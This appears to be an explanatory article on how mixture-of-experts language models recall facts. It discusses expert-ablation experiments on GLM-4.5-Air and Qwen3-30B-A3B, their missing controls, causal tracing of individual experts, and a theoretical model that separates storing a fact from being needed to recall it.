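They used 783 difficult questions, each in 12, 31 or 42 languages, on local knowledge and prehistory. One asks which species people usually associate with the first stone tools. GLM-4.5-Air answered 482 of the questions correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. It got 292 wrong in every language and only nine right in every language. The method works on the 482 mixed cases, in these steps:

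1. Record the gate weight of every expert for every token of the question and the model's answer, and average over the tokens. This gives one number per expert and language.
2. Drop the first and last few layers, where routing depends heavily on the language.
3. Drop the experts that rank among the top 1% by weight for more than 5% of the questions in a dataset. These are probably general-purpose, and they make up about 5% of all experts.
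4. Subtract each expert's average weight in that language, so that an expert that always runs for Romanian doesn't stand out on a Romanian question.
5. Keep the experts whose weights are reliably higher in the languages where the model succeeded.
6. If more than 25 remain, keep the 25 that separate the languages best.

The fifth step uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every successful language with every failed one and counts how often the successful language has the higher weight. With three of each, there are nine pairs. For an expert unrelated to success, the successful language would have the higher weight in all nine pairs about once in 20 times, which just meets the 5% threshold.

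That threshold would let many experts through by chance, since GLM-4.5-Air has nearly 4,500 in the remaining layers. An expert's median weight must therefore also be higher in the successful languages, by at least 0.01 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.005 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. These differences are substantial, since the average expert's weight is 1/128, or about 0.008.

Finally, the researchers switched off the experts they had found for a question and asked the question again in every language. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of randomly chosen experts and, separately, the experts found for another question.

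| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one expert found | 381 | 325 |
| Experts switched off per question, on average | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Correct answers beforehand, all languages | 3,789 | 2,536 |
| Became wrong without the question's own experts | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Became wrong without another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Became wrong without random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
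| Questions with no correct answer left in any language | 69 | 38 |

### How specific the damage is

Switching off about 20 of GLM-4.5-Air's 5,760 routed experts turned nearly half of its correct answers wrong. General damage can't explain this, because switching off the same experts affected only 7.3% of answers to other questions. That is hardly more than any small disturbance would cause, since about 1% to 2% of answers change between runs anyway. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model's recall of a specific fact can depend on a few particular experts.

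Different facts share experts, though. The 381 questions produced about 7,800 selections from fewer than 4,500 eligible experts, so an eligible expert was selected for almost two questions on average. A model that knows millions of facts must use each expert for a great many of them, and it seems to be the combination of experts that is specific to a fact.

The evidence would be stronger with another control: switching off experts whose gate weights on the same question are equally high, but no higher in the languages where the model succeeded than in those where it failed. The selected experts run a lot on their own question by definition, while random experts, or those chosen for another question, may hardly run on it at all. Some of the gap between 48.0% and 7.3% could therefore arise because the researchers switched off experts that the model was using.

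The other missing control is a comparison with another question about the same kind of fact. If an expert served all questions about birthplaces, switching it off would make the model answer all of them wrongly but wouldn't affect a question about rivers. Pairing questions at random would rarely reveal this. The prehistory questions partly address the problem because they share a subject. Among them, switching off a question's own experts made 47.5% of correct answers wrong, compared with 8.0% when another question's experts were switched off, so the experts probably serve something narrower than a whole school subject.

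Because the average includes the answer's tokens, experts that help to spell out "Homo habilis" would get more weight in languages where the model answered correctly, and could pass the test. Switching them off could spoil the answer even if the model had already retrieved it. Averaging over only the tokens before the answer would avoid this, but Bandarkar and colleagues included the whole text because they didn't want to assume when retrieval happens.

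Another experiment used 11 English wordings of each question from one of the datasets in place of translations. In GLM-4.5-Air, switching off the experts found this way made 34.5% of correct answers wrong, compared with 50.1% for experts found with translations. With fewer versions to compare, the test has less power, and it found experts for only 47 questions instead of 125. The method still worked to some extent within one language, so it isn't just detecting experts that process particular languages.

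### Answers that survive

With the experts switched off, GLM-4.5-Air still gave a little over half of its correct answers, and only 69 of the 381 facts (18%) were lost in every language. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that small clusters of experts encode facts and that other pathways provide backup routes to them.

A fact could also survive because the method missed some of the important experts. It never switches off general-purpose experts, experts in the outer layers, or GLM-4.5-Air's shared expert. Raising the limit of 25 experts per question did little additional damage, but the method still excludes these experts at a higher limit.

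Switching off the selected experts was much less effective at removing facts that the model originally recalled correctly in more than 80% of languages. The more likely explanation is that the model has more ways of recalling these better-known facts, or recalls them by a wider margin. The drop in effectiveness might instead be a statistical effect, because few failed languages remain for comparison. However, the test should be just as weak when few languages succeeded, and the researchers found no similar drop there.

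Switching off the selected experts also corrected 3.9% of GLM-4.5-Air's wrong answers. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that the disruption can push the model onto a different route that happens to reach the right answer. If so, the same should happen on questions the model already answered correctly, where it would go unnoticed because the answer stays the same. The 48.0% figure would then understate how much the selected experts matter.

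The 3.9% figure is weak evidence for backup copies of particular facts, because switching off random experts produced the same figure. It is also only about two percentage points above the variation between runs. Even if there is a second route to a fact, there may not be a second copy, because both routes could end at the same expert.

The selection of facts also limits the conclusion. The method works only on facts that the model recalls in some languages but not in others, and these probably depend on the fewest components. Facts as familiar as the capital of France would rarely qualify. So the 48.0% is probably higher than the same procedure would give for a well-known fact.

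### Storing a fact and being needed to recall it

An expert stores a fact if its own weights supply the link between the subject and the answer. For example, given a hidden state that represents Paris and the request for a country, but doesn't yet contain "France", the expert's output points towards "France". A model needs an expert to recall a fact if it can't recall the fact with that expert switched off.

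A model may not need an expert that stores a fact, because another expert may have a copy. It may also need experts that store nothing about the fact, such as one that helps a later router select the right expert, or one that turns the retrieved country into a word in the right language.

Li and colleagues found a case where the needed component was an attention head rather than an expert. Suppressing this one head in Qwen1.5-MoE lowered the MRR by 29% and cut the gate weights of the experts that normally ran by about half. Forcing a single later expert to run brought the MRR back to 85% of its original level, so at least part of the loss came from the router no longer selecting the right expert, whose weights were intact.

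Bandarkar and colleagues tried something similar in the languages where their models failed, but raising the router scores of the experts they had identified didn't help. They reason that the hidden state probably lacked features that earlier layers should have supplied. In key-value terms, running an expert is useless if the incoming hidden state doesn't match the key. The trial was brief, but it suggests that failures across languages often involve more than sending a question to the wrong expert. The result fits equally well whether the experts store the fact or only process it.

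Restoring an expert's output instead of removing it avoids some of the side effects of ablation. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the model's preference for the right answer, "Virginia", over a false one, "Milan". The preference is the difference between the two words' scores before the model converts them into probabilities. They then did the following:

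1. Run the prompt normally and save the experts' outputs at the last token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which weakens the preference.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one layer's saved output, and measure how much of the preference returns.
4. Do the same for one expert at a time, keeping the router's choices fixed so that no substitute runs.

In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 raised the preference by 0.90 on average over 128 facts. Restoring only expert 69 in that layer raised it by 0.46, about half as much. This was 0.40 more than the gain from restoring another expert that had also run. An increase of 0.46 multiplies the odds of "Virginia" against "Milan" by about 1.6. Using expert 69's output from a different fact did not help (−0.03), so the useful output was specific to the fact.

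In Mixtral, the best candidate expert in layer 19 did worse than the expert running beside it. But restoring the pair the router had selected worked better than restoring other pairs. The same kind of test therefore points to a combination of experts in Mixtral, rather than to a single expert as in the other model.

Even the Qwen3 result doesn't show that expert 69 stores 128 facts. The search considered only experts that ran for at least half of the facts it used, which favours experts with a general role. Expert 69 is also in layer 44 of 48, among the last layers, which Bandarkar and colleagues left out because experts there mostly deal with output. Earlier layers may already have found "Virginia", and expert 69 may only strengthen that answer. The expert's output would still differ from fact to fact, because its input does. Lu and colleagues write that their effects "do not identify knowledge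 storage".

One could test this by checking whether the answer can already be recovered from the hidden state just before the expert runs. If it can, the expert is passing the answer on. If it can be recovered only afterwards, the expert is a much better candidate for storing the link, although it might store only part of a fact spread across several experts.

### A model whose storage is known

The distinction is exact in Nandakumar and colleagues' one-layer theoretical model. The router uses only the sentence template to send each kind of fact to its own expert. The model runs one expert per token, and a separate attention head passes the subject to that expert.

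Removing that head would stop the model from recalling any of the facts, even though the experts would still store them all. Removing an expert would destroy the facts it stores. Even in a model this simple, we couldn't distinguish these cases by recording only wrong answers.

The construction also predicts a different pattern from the one Bandarkar and colleagues looked for. The router's choice of expert depends only on the template, so any two questions about the same relation use the same expert, and the model fails on both when it is switched off. Switching off the experts used for one question should therefore do as much damage to the other as switching off its own. Bandarkar and colleagues did not include this comparison as a control.

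Real models needn't resemble the construction, since they have dozens of layers, run several experts per token, and have routers that can respond to the subject as well as the wording. Even the small models that Nandakumar and colleagues trained came close to it only when the training objective rewarded sending each kind of fact to an assigned expert. Very different arrangements of the same facts gave almost the same accuracy. With 20 kinds of fact and seven experts, accuracy was 89.6% with no such reward, 90.1% with a penalty for uneven use of the experts, and 91.2% with the reward.

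Models like these would be useful for testing methods that locate facts. In the version trained with the reward, researchers know which expert should handle each kind of fact, and could confirm it by inspecting the weights. They could then apply a method such as neuron scoring or restoration without using that information, and count how often it identified the right expert.
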